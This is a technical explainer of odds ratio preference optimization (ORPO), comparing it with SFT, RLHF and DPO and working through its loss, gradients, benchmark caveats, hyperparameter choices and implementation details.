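# Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO): Instruction Tuning and Preference Training in One Stage

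## Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and the usual two stages

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) is a method for training language models to follow instructions and to prefer better answers over worse ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne of KAIST, a research university in South Korea, introduced it in *ORPO* (March 2024). Most developers use a separate training run for each of these goals, but ORPO combines them in one. It adds a small penalty on the worse answer to the ordinary loss for imitating the better one, and it doesn't need the frozen second copy of the model that the most common preference method uses.

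### From predicting tokens to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to one. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. To write a longer text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually comes next in the text more probable.

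The probability that a model π gives to a response y after a prompt x is written π(y|x), and it is the product of the response's token probabilities. If the model gives a response's three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, then π(y|x) is 0.36. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here about −1.02). Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so a long response has a tiny probability however good it is. Some methods, including ORPO, therefore average the log-probability over tokens.

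A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "How do I boil an egg?", it may well produce more questions about eggs, because many web pages look like that. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical text on training after pretraining, describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the step that makes a model answer instead of continuing the text. In SFT, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses by minimizing −log π(y|x), the negative log-likelihood. For the three-token response above, the loss is 1.02, and it falls as the model puts more probability on each token. When training on conversations, developers can leave the user's words out of the loss. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*,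 computing the loss only on the assistant's responses.

SFT needs one good answer per prompt. A preference pair has two, with a label for which is better. Take the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" and these responses:

- Chosen: "The green pigment chlorophyll breaks down, and yellow pigments that were already in the leaf become visible."
- Rejected: "Leaves turn yellow because it is autumn, which is the season when leaves change color."

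Both responses are fluent and on topic, but only the chosen one explains anything. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A person who could not write the better answer can often still recognize it. SFT on the chosen response does not use the rejected one.

### Learning from pairs: RLHF and DPO

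The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, laid it out in three steps: SFT, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. The reward model is a network that gives each response a single number, r. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

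Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase the reward of its responses, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The procedure works, but it requires training several models and generating new text throughout reinforcement learning.

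Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective, reward minus a penalty of strength β for drift from the reference. The best possible model under that objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Solving this for r gives the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the model's own probabilities:

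L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one (w and l for "winner" and "loser").
- π_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its parameters.
- π_ref is the reference model, whose parameters never change.
- β scales the comparison and controls how far the model may move from the reference.
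- σ is the logistic function again.

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), whose recipe became a standard for open models, describes a loop that runs the frozen SFT model on both responses and records their probabilities, runs the model in training on the same two responses, computes the loss, and updates the model in training. *Zephyr* sets β to 0.1.

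DPO divides each response's probability by the probability the reference model gives it, so the loss depends on how much training has changed those probabilities. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the rejected one 10⁻²⁵, perhaps because the rejected one is shorter. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to about 0.63, but the rejected response is still 25,000 times more probable than the chosen one. DPO can thus count a pair as correctly ranked while the model is still more likely to produce the worse answer. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) criticizes DPO for this mismatch. In DPO's defense, raw probabilities reflect length and common phrasing as well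 as quality, and dividing by the reference removes much of the effect of length and phrasing.

DPO uses the SFT model both as the starting point for training and as the reference against which the trained model is compared. When no SFT model exists for a preference dataset, Rafailov and colleagues first create a reference model by training on the chosen responses.

### The datasets and the tests

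Three public datasets supply most of the training data in experiments on ORPO.

UltraChat is a set of about 1.5 million multi-turn dialogues for SFT. Ding and colleagues generated it with two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user, so it contains no human queries. Tunstall and colleagues filtered it to about 200,000 dialogues after a model trained on the full set made capitalization errors and tended to begin answers by saying it had no personal experience.

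Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with 63,967 prompts. They drew four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To turn the scores into pairs, Tunstall and colleagues took the response with the highest mean score as chosen. They picked the rejected response at random from the other three, instead of always taking the worst, to get variety and harder comparisons.

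Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains human judgments of which responses are more helpful or harmful ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"). In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers converse with a model that gave two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to elicit harmful responses and picked the more harmful one.

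Four tests measure the results, and a language model is the judge in all of them.

| Test | Prompts | Compared with | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500, mostly technical | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
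| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | Nothing | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Mean grade from 1 to 10 |

Model judges are cheap and agree with people fairly well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 matched human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans matched each other. But GPT-4's verdicts also depended on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time.

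Length is the bias that matters most for comparing training methods, since a method can gain wins just by making a model wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted one GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be verbose, and its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Switching from the concise prompt to the verbose one raised the LC win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Arena-Hard win rates, as usually reported in these comparisons, are not corrected for length in this way.

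MT-Bench separates methods poorly, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points is weak evidence that one method is better than another. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 leading models and found that 22.6% of pairs had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals on MT-Bench, against 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard, so they had a stake in the outcome, but Meng and colleagues reached the same conclusion about MT-Bench from their own experiments. In one of their settings, an SFT model and nine preference-trained versions of it all scored between 7.5 and 7.8 with GPT-4 as judge, while their length-controlled win rates ranged from 17.1% to 32.1%.

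Another problem is that GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 models also judge the tests. Training on this dataset moves a model toward GPT-4's preferences, and the tests then measure how well it matches them. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is known to favor models distilled from it. The problem is worse for claims that a small model rivals a large one than for comparisons between two methods trained on the same pairs.

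### Why SFT usually comes first

The best-known evidence for the two-stage order is an ablation by Tunstall and colleagues on the base model Mistral 7B. Applying DPO directly to the base model gave a score of 4.76 on MT-Bench and a win rate of 30.8% on AlpacaEval 1. SFT alone gave 6.64 and 85.7%, and SFT followed by one epoch of DPO (one pass over the data) gave 7.00 and 86.1%. Replacing DPO with a second round of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers gave 6.19 and 78.5%, below the scores for SFT alone.

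These figures strongly support using SFT. The gain from a single epoch of DPO is less clear, because it is only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well within the standard error of 1.2. The final Zephyr model, trained with three epochs of DPO, did much better, scoring 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

The model without SFT could answer a simple riddle about overtaking someone in a race, but then it kept emitting the markers that open new turns in a conversation. It had not learned the chat format, which SFT teaches but a comparison between two well-formatted answers does not. The ablation removed the imitation loss altogether, so it did not test applying the imitation loss and a preference loss together, which is what ORPO does.

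In late 2026, developers still mostly train models in stages, often ending with reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes DPO as typically following SFT in modern recipes. The preference stage varies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO, so the feedback applies to responses the model has just written rather than to a fixed set of pairs.

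### What ORPO assumes

ORPO starts from the base model and trains on preference pairs alone. At every step it sums the SFT loss on the chosen response and a weighted term that compares the odds of the two responses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, call this one-stage training, as opposed to the two-stage sequence of SFT and then a separate preference run. The argument of Hong and colleagues has four premises:

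1. A mild penalty suffices. SFT on the chosen responses does most of the work, and a weak push away from the rejected ones is enough to add the preference.
2. Odds suit the task better than probabilities. The odds of a response are P/(1 − P), where P is its probability averaged per token; for the three-token response above, P is about 0.71 and the odds are about 2.5.
3. Training needs no reference model, because the loss compares the two responses under the current model directly.
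4. One stage can replace two, with no loss of quality against SFT followed by a method such as DPO.

The premises can hold or fail independently. SimPO (Meng et al.) also drops the reference model, but it compares average log probabilities without converting them to odds and starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

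## The ORPO loss and the problem it answers

Hong and colleagues motivate ORPO with a pilot experiment on OPT-350M, a language model from Meta with 350 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and, for every batch, recorded the log-probability it gave the rejected responses. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, although the model never trained on a rejected response. In some cases the rejected response had the higher log-probability.

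SFT taught the model what dialogue looks like, but it also made the rejected responses more likely. In two-stage training, the preference stage has to correct this afterwards, while ORPO's extra term penalizes those responses from the first training step.

### Why the rejected responses became more probable

Hong and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood computed token by token. At each position, this loss sums −y_i log p_i over the whole vocabulary, where p_i is the probability of token i, and y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. They argue that, because of these zeros, the loss does not directly penalize the scores of the other tokens, so nothing keeps the probability of the rejected response low.

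This is not quite right. A language model computes a raw score z_i, called a logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Every score appears in the denominator, so the loss depends on all of them. Its derivative with respect to z_i is p_i − y_i, which is negative for the correct token and positive for every other token. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the correct token's score and lowers all the others, especially those to which the model assigned high probability.

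Suppose a prompt asks why leaves turn yellow, and the chosen response begins with "The" while the rejected one begins with "Leaves". The model initially gives "The" a probability of 0.4 and "Leaves" and "In" 0.3 each. Training on the chosen response, with one gradient step of size 1 on the scores, changes these probabilities to 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. This makes the rejected response's first word less likely without an extra term in the loss.

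After the first word, however, the model predicts each token of the rejected response from that response's own beginning, such as "Leaves turn yellow because". Training on the chosen response never includes this context, so softmax normalization doesn't directly affect these predictions. They still change because the same parameters produce the predictions in both contexts, and an update that makes one plain English answer about leaves more likely tends to make similar answers more likely too. The pilot's rise must therefore come from generalization between similar responses, and the lack of a penalty explains only why the rise wasn't stopped.

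Ren and Sutherland (2024) measured both effects in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 chosen responses from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability each model assigned to various other texts as answers to 500 of the training prompts.

| Text tested as an answer | Log-probability during SFT |
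|---|---|
| The chosen response | Rises throughout |
| The rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A paraphrase of the chosen response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The chosen response to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| The chosen response's words in random order | Falls throughout |

Their explanation is that each update raises the probability of text that resembles the chosen response, while normalization lowers the probability of everything else, since the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. Early in training, the first effect is stronger for any normal English text. As the model learns the chosen responses, the updates shrink, and the effect of normalization becomes stronger. Scrambled words resemble the chosen response too little to benefit from the updates, so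 their probability falls from the start. This is good support for the generalization account, because a mere absence of penalty would affect real and scrambled sentences in the same way.

It also leaves open why the log-probabilities of the rejected responses kept rising in the pilot. The likely reason is the number of passes over the data. Ren and Sutherland trained on the same 5,000 examples for several epochs. Hong and colleagues used one epoch for SFT in their experiments, and if they did the same in the pilot, every batch was new to the model when they recorded its log-probabilities. Both curves would then reflect what the model had learned from earlier conversations, which raises the log-probability of a new rejected response about as much as that of a new chosen one.

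A rise in the probability of rejected responses isn't a fault in itself. Both responses in an HH-RLHF pair are usually fluent, and a good chat model should assign both a higher probability than a base model does. Preference depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which SFT does not target.

### Earlier losses with a penalty or a comparison

Hong and colleagues took part of the idea from unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each token on a list of unwanted tokens, such as words the model has just used. The term is close to zero while the token's probability p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that it extends to a whole response y as log(1 − p(y)). ORPO discourages the rejected response in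 each pair instead of using a list of unwanted tokens.

RRHF and SLiC-HF, both from 2023, had already combined a supervised loss with a preference loss. The preference loss compares the log-probabilities of two responses under the current model, and the supervised loss keeps the model close to good answers. Both methods use a hinge, so the comparison adds nothing to the loss once the better response is far enough ahead. RRHF averages the log-probabilities over tokens, as ORPO does, whereas SLiC-HF sums them and requires a fixed margin. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework for combining preference losses, groups ORPO with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), another method that has a supervised term and no reference model.

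The general form of ORPO's loss was therefore not new in March 2024. Hong and colleagues changed the quantity being compared, using the odds, and argued that the combined loss makes a separate SFT run unnecessary. Hong's blog post *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)* describes the aim as a stronger pull toward the chosen response and a "minor penalty" on the rejected one.

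### From token probabilities to the loss

For a prompt x and a response y of m tokens, Hong and colleagues start from the average log-probability per token:

log P(y|x) = (1/m) · Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t stands for all the tokens before it. P itself is the m-th root of the product of the token probabilities, or in other words their geometric mean. This is the per-token likelihood, and its odds are

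odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

Odds of 1 correspond to P = 0.5. They approach zero as P does, and they grow without limit as P approaches 1. The preference term compares the odds of the chosen response y_w with those of the rejected response y_l:

L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) )

The full loss adds this to the supervised loss, and training minimizes the average over all pairs:

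L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_SFT is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, which equals −log P(y_w|x) when averaged over tokens. The weight λ sets how much the comparison counts, and σ is the logistic function, as in DPO.

Suppose the model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −0.5 and the rejected one −0.7. The calculation goes as follows:

| Quantity | Chosen | Rejected |
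|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Per-token likelihood P | 0.607 | 0.497 |
| 1 − P | 0.393 | 0.503 |
| Odds | 1.54 | 0.99 |

The odds ratio is 1.56 and its logarithm is 0.45. The logistic function turns 0.45 into 0.61, and −log 0.61 gives a preference loss of 0.49. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.49, or about 0.55, so roughly nine-tenths of it comes from SFT. If the two responses had equal odds, the preference loss would be log 2, or 0.69. It approaches zero as the odds ratio grows.

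The value 0.61 has a simple interpretation. Imagine two independent coins, one landing heads with probability 0.607 and the other with probability 0.497. If exactly one of them lands heads, the chance that it is the first coin is 0.61. In symbols, with P_w and P_l for the two per-token likelihoods, this is

σ(log odds ratio) = P_w(1 − P_l) / ( P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) )

Taking the negative logarithm splits the preference loss into three parts, as Gorbatovski and colleagues show:

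L_OR = −log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log( P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) )

The first part repeats the supervised loss, and the second is the unlikelihood penalty on the rejected response. In the example they are 0.50 and 0.69, and the third part, −0.69, brings the sum back to 0.49. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that ORPO's separate supervised term may be redundant because the preference term already contains it.

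The algebra is correct, but the third part can cancel the effect of the first. L_OR depends only on the ratio of the odds. If both odds in the example fell to a tenth of their values, L_OR would still be 0.49, but P for the chosen response would drop from 0.607 to 0.134 and the supervised loss would rise from 0.5 to 2.0. A base model trained on L_OR alone could therefore separate the two responses while becoming worse at producing either. The supervised term prevents this. The redundancy argument is much more plausible after a separate SFT run, when the model can already produce good answers.

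Hong's blog post puts a minus sign in front of the whole loss and writes L_OR without one. Read literally, with L_SFT as the negative log-likelihood, that version would train the model to avoid the chosen response. The paper's version, given above, has the right signs.

### Why the loss needs an average over tokens

P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, it is no longer strictly a probability. Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it, but this would require P to be the probability of the response. For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5 at every step. Each of the four possible two-token responses has a true probability of 0.25 but a P of 0.5, so the four values of P add up to 2 instead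 of 1.

P is best thought of as the probability of a typical token in the response, given the text before it, and the odds as the ratio of that probability to the combined probability of every other token in the vocabulary. Odds of 1.54 therefore don't mean that the model will write this response more often than not. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 has these odds, but the probability of the full response is e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44.

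Without averaging the log-probability over tokens, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference except for very short responses. For a true probability π of 4 × 10^−44, 1 − π is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The odds then equal the probability, the odds ratio equals the probability ratio, and ORPO becomes a probability-ratio loss with a supervised term. Even a ten-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 has a true probability of 0.0067, which makes the odds less than 1% larger than the probability.

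The sums would also be far too large for the logistic function. The table below gives the preference loss for two pairs, first with summed log-probabilities and then with averages. In both pairs, the chosen response averages −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.7.

| Length, chosen / rejected | Log odds ratio, sums | Loss, sums | Log odds ratio, averages | Loss, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
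| 200 / 200 tokens | 40 | 4 × 10^−18 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 300 / 200 tokens | −10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

With sums, the first pair has almost no loss, so the model would learn almost nothing from it, although the two responses are only moderately far apart per token. In the second pair, the chosen response looks much worse than the rejected one because it is 100 tokens longer. The loss of 10 would cause a large update in response to a difference in length. DPO can work with sums because its reference model removes much of the effect of length. ORPO has no reference model, and *RainbowPO* accordingly describes ORPO's use of P as a form of length regularization.

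Averaging makes the preference loss less sensitive to differences confined to one place in the responses. Suppose that two 200-token solutions to a problem differ in one digit, and that the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.8. If the model assigns the remaining tokens the same probabilities in both, the wrong solution is eight times more probable, but the average log-probabilities differ by only 0.01. The preference loss is then about 0.7, just above its value for a tie and much the same as for a pair that differs only in a trivial choice of words. Pairs that differ throughout, in tone or in structure, produce larger differences in the average, which fits Hong and colleagues' description of the rejected responses as examples of an unwanted "style".

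### How strong the penalty should be

Hong and colleagues repeated the pilot on the same model and dataset, adding the preference term with λ = 1.0. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose about as much as under plain SFT, while that of the rejected responses fell. Since the two runs differ in little else, this is fairly direct evidence that the term can have the intended effect.

However, they chose smaller weights for the larger models: 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. They write that ORPO needs no special hyperparameter and that they set only the learning rate and the number of epochs, but λ must also be chosen. They tried three values of λ on Mistral 7B, trained on UltraFeedback.

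| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Became more probable | Did not become less probable; stayed close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | Became more probable | Became less probable |
| 1.0 | Became less probable | Became less probable, and by more |

With λ at 1.0, the preference term overrode the supervised term. The chosen and rejected responses both lost probability while the gap between them grew. This can happen because L_OR depends only on the ratio of their odds. It did not happen with OPT-350M at the same weight, so a value of λ that works for one model and dataset can be too high for another.

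The result at 0.1 is more awkward, because Hong and colleagues used this weight for the two Mistral models they released. They call the preference term a penalty on the rejected responses, but at this weight those responses did not become any less likely. Hong and colleagues say that the model reduced L_OR by making the chosen responses more likely instead. The loss can fall even if the chosen response gains no more log-probability than the rejected one. If both average log-probabilities in the worked example rise by 0.2, to −0.3 and −0.5, the gap between them is unchanged. But the odds grow faster as P approaches 1, so the log odds ratio increases from 0.45 to 0.62 and the preference loss falls from 0.49 to 0.43. Ordinary SFT on similar responses can raise both log-probabilities together in this way. An increasing log odds ratio during training is therefore weak evidence that a model has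 learned the preference, and it is better to look at the two log-probabilities separately.

The term may still have had an effect at λ = 0.1. SFT alone might have raised the probability of the rejected responses more, in which case the penalty limited the increase. The term might also have raised the probability of the chosen responses further. Hong and colleagues did not include λ = 0 in this ablation, so the curves cannot show how much of the outcome came from the term. They are consistent with the premise that a mild penalty suffices, but they would look similar if the penalty had hardly mattered.

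The effect on the quality of answers was mixed. Hong and colleagues compared λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0 on the categories of MT-Bench:

- With λ = 1.0 the model scored lower in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where questions usually have a definite answer.
- It scored higher in STEM explanations, the humanities and roleplay, where many different answers can be good.

They infer that a large margin makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses in the dataset, which helps with open-ended writing but hurts on questions with one right answer. This is hard to reconcile with their own curves, in which the chosen responses became less probable at λ = 1.0. The model may have learned the general style of those responses while losing accuracy on particular tokens, but the ablation did not test for that. MT-Bench also provides weak evidence here, since it has only ten prompts per category.

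Gorbatovski and colleagues found a different value of λ to be best. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with one-stage losses that use odds, including ORPO, and tried λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 with several learning rates, for one and two epochs. The best value was 1.0, especially after two epochs. Since that was the highest value they tried, the optimum could be higher. They judged models by AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, and better results with strong weights on those tests would be consistent with the gains that Hong and colleagues saw in open-ended categories. But the finding is evidence against treating 0.1 as a general default, and against the broader claim that preference training needs only a mild penalty.

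### Writing the loss in code

A training step needs the average log-probability of each response. The remaining calculation takes a few lines:

```
# lp_w, lp_l: average log-probability per token of the
# chosen and rejected responses, from the current model

log_odds_ratio = (lp_w - lp_l) \
               - (log1p(-exp(lp_w)) - log1p(-exp(lp_l)))

preference_loss = softplus(-log_odds_ratio)
sft_loss        = -lp_w

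loss = mean(sft_loss + lam * preference_loss)
```

The code works with logarithms instead of computing the odds, using the identity log odds = log P − log(1 − P). It computes log(1 − P) as log1p(−P), which stays precise when P is small. The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), gives −log σ(−z) without first computing σ(−z), which might round to zero.

The code still fails when P is so close to 1 that exp(lp) rounds to 1, because it then takes the logarithm of zero and the loss becomes infinite or undefined. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, this happens once P exceeds about 0.998. A model can reach that on a short response it has memorized. Computing these lines in 32-bit precision removes most of the risk, and log(−expm1(lp)), where expm1(z) is e^z − 1, is more accurate than the log1p form when P is near 1.

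The implementation in EasyDeL, an open-source training library (Zare Chavoshi, 2025, *Source code for easydel.trainers.odds_ratio_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*), stacks the chosen and rejected responses into one batch, runs the model on it once, and computes the log odds ratio in the same log1p form as above. It then applies the logistic function and the logarithm in separate steps, which in principle fails when the log odds ratio is below about −100, because σ rounds to zero. The per-token averaging that protects the training signal also means the log odds ratio practically never gets that low.

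The formula leaves open whether the supervised term covers the prompt, although L_SFT is written as the loss on the chosen response given the prompt. In the same code, for models that read the prompt and response as one sequence, as nearly all chat models do, Zare Chavoshi uses the entire input except the padding as the target of the supervised loss. The model therefore also trains to predict the user's words. The odds are computed from a separate set of labels, which can leave out the prompt even when the supervised term includes it.

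This changes the balance between the two terms. If a prompt has 300 tokens and a response has 200, averaging over all 500 gives the response 40% of the weight in the supervised term. Relative to the supervised loss on the response, the preference term at λ = 0.1 then has the same weight as it would at λ = 0.25 if the supervised term covered only the response. Two programs can therefore run ORPO with λ = 0.1 on the same data but balance the objectives differently, and the difference grows with prompt length. Comparing results across libraries requires checking which tokens each term includes.

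The weight's name can also cause confusion. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some libraries call λ "beta", but in DPO and related losses beta scales the score inside the logistic function. EasyDeL's settings documentation puts beta inside the function, while its code multiplies the finished preference loss by beta. In the worked example, with beta set to 0.1, the preference term is 0.67 under the documented formula and 0.05 under the code.

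The names of logged quantities can be similarly misleading. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library defines `log_odds_chosen` as the mean log odds ratio and `log_odds_ratio` as the mean of log σ(log odds ratio). The worked example would be logged as 0.45 under the first name and −0.49 under the second. When `log_odds_ratio` climbs toward zero, the preference loss is shrinking.

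Before training, Hong and colleagues removed pairs in which the two responses were identical or either was empty. Identical responses always have a log odds ratio of zero, so the comparison contributes a constant 0.69 and the model learns nothing from it. An empty response has no tokens to average over, so P is undefined. They also dropped prompts longer than 1,024 tokens and cut each sequence off at 1,024 tokens for HH-RLHF and 2,048 for UltraFeedback, so that enough room remained for the response.

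## How the gradient acts on each response

Each training step moves the model's parameters a short way against the gradient of the loss, which is the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to all the parameters. For ORPO's preference term, this gradient is a weighted difference of ∇log P_w and ∇log P_l, the directions that raise the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses fastest. The weights determine how strongly a step raises the chosen response's likelihood and lowers the rejected response's, so they directly measure how mild the penalty is.

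### Deriving the two weights

Let z be the log odds ratio, so that L_OR = −log σ(z). The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z), and e^z is the odds ratio itself. Hong and colleagues call the size of this derivative δ:

δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio)

The next step is the derivative of the log odds, log P − log(1 − P). If log P rises by a small amount ε, then P rises by εP, and −log(1 − P) rises by εP/(1 − P). Adding the two increases gives ε/(1 − P), so ∇log odds = ∇log P / (1 − P). The chain rule combines these results:

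∇L_OR = −δ · [ ∇log P_w / (1 − P_w) − ∇log P_l / (1 − P_l) ]

The factor δ is 0.5 when the two responses have equal odds. It approaches 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds and 0 when the chosen one does, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence on training. But δ falls slowly: the odds ratio must reach 19 before δ drops to 0.05, for example with P at 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.17 for the rejected one.

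The factor β that Gorbatovski and colleagues added inside the logistic function controls how quickly δ falls. Their mathematics experiments used ORPO's preference term alone after a separate SFT run, and the best values of β were 0.001 and 0.005. At those values δ stays very close to 0.5 for any realistic pair, so the reduced influence of correctly ranked pairs can't have contributed much to the results.

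Writing the odds in terms of P simplifies the weights. If a_w is the weight on the chosen response and a_l the weight on the rejected one, then

a_w = P_l / (P_w + P_l − 2·P_w·P_l)

a_l = a_w · (1 − P_w) / (1 − P_l)

In the worked example, where P is 0.607 for the chosen response and 0.497 for the rejected one, δ is 0.39, a_w is 0.99 and a_l is 0.78. Multiplying by λ = 0.1 reduces these two weights to 0.099 and 0.078. The supervised term adds a weight of 1 to the chosen response, bringing its total to about 1.10. This is 14 times the weight on the rejected response, so "minor penalty" is a fair description for a pair like this one.

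The penalty is small only because λ is small, not because ORPO uses odds. A probability-ratio loss on the same pair, −log σ(log P_w − log P_l), gives both responses a weight of P_l/(P_w + P_l), or 0.45. ORPO's preference term is therefore about twice as strong at the same λ.

### Two mistakes in the original explanation

In the March 2024 preprint, Hong and colleagues give the gradient without its minus sign because their derivation starts from log σ(z) instead of −log σ(z). Anyone who hand-coded this formula for gradient descent would train the model to prefer the rejected responses. The error doesn't affect normal training, because the software computes the gradient from the loss automatically. Hong and colleagues also omit a minus sign in the derivative of log(1 − P), but the lines that follow use the correct sign. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the correct gradient.

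The other mistake, which affects the argument, is Hong and colleagues' claim that dividing by 1 − P amplifies a response's gradient when its likelihood is low. The factor 1/(1 − P) actually grows with likelihood, from 1.1 when P is 0.1 to 10 when P is 0.9. In their next sentence, they write that adaptation to the chosen responses speeds up as the likelihood increases, which agrees with the formula but contradicts their claim.

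They later cite this part of the gradient to help explain how quickly ORPO teaches a base model from limited data. For that explanation to work, the amplification would have to be strongest at the start of training, when the model gives the responses a low likelihood. But 1 − P is then closest to 1 and changes the gradient least. The fast early learning more likely comes from the supervised term.

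### How the weights change with likelihood

The table gives the weights from the preference term before multiplying by λ. The probability-ratio loss always gives the two responses equal weights.

| P chosen | P rejected | ORPO, chosen | ORPO, rejected | Probability ratio, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 0.607 | 0.497 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 0.497 | 0.607 | 1.21 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
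| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.66 |

When both likelihoods are small, the product P_w·P_l is negligible and both values of 1 − P are close to 1. ORPO's weights then match those of a probability-ratio loss with β = 1, so using odds instead of probabilities matters only once the model predicts the responses fairly well.

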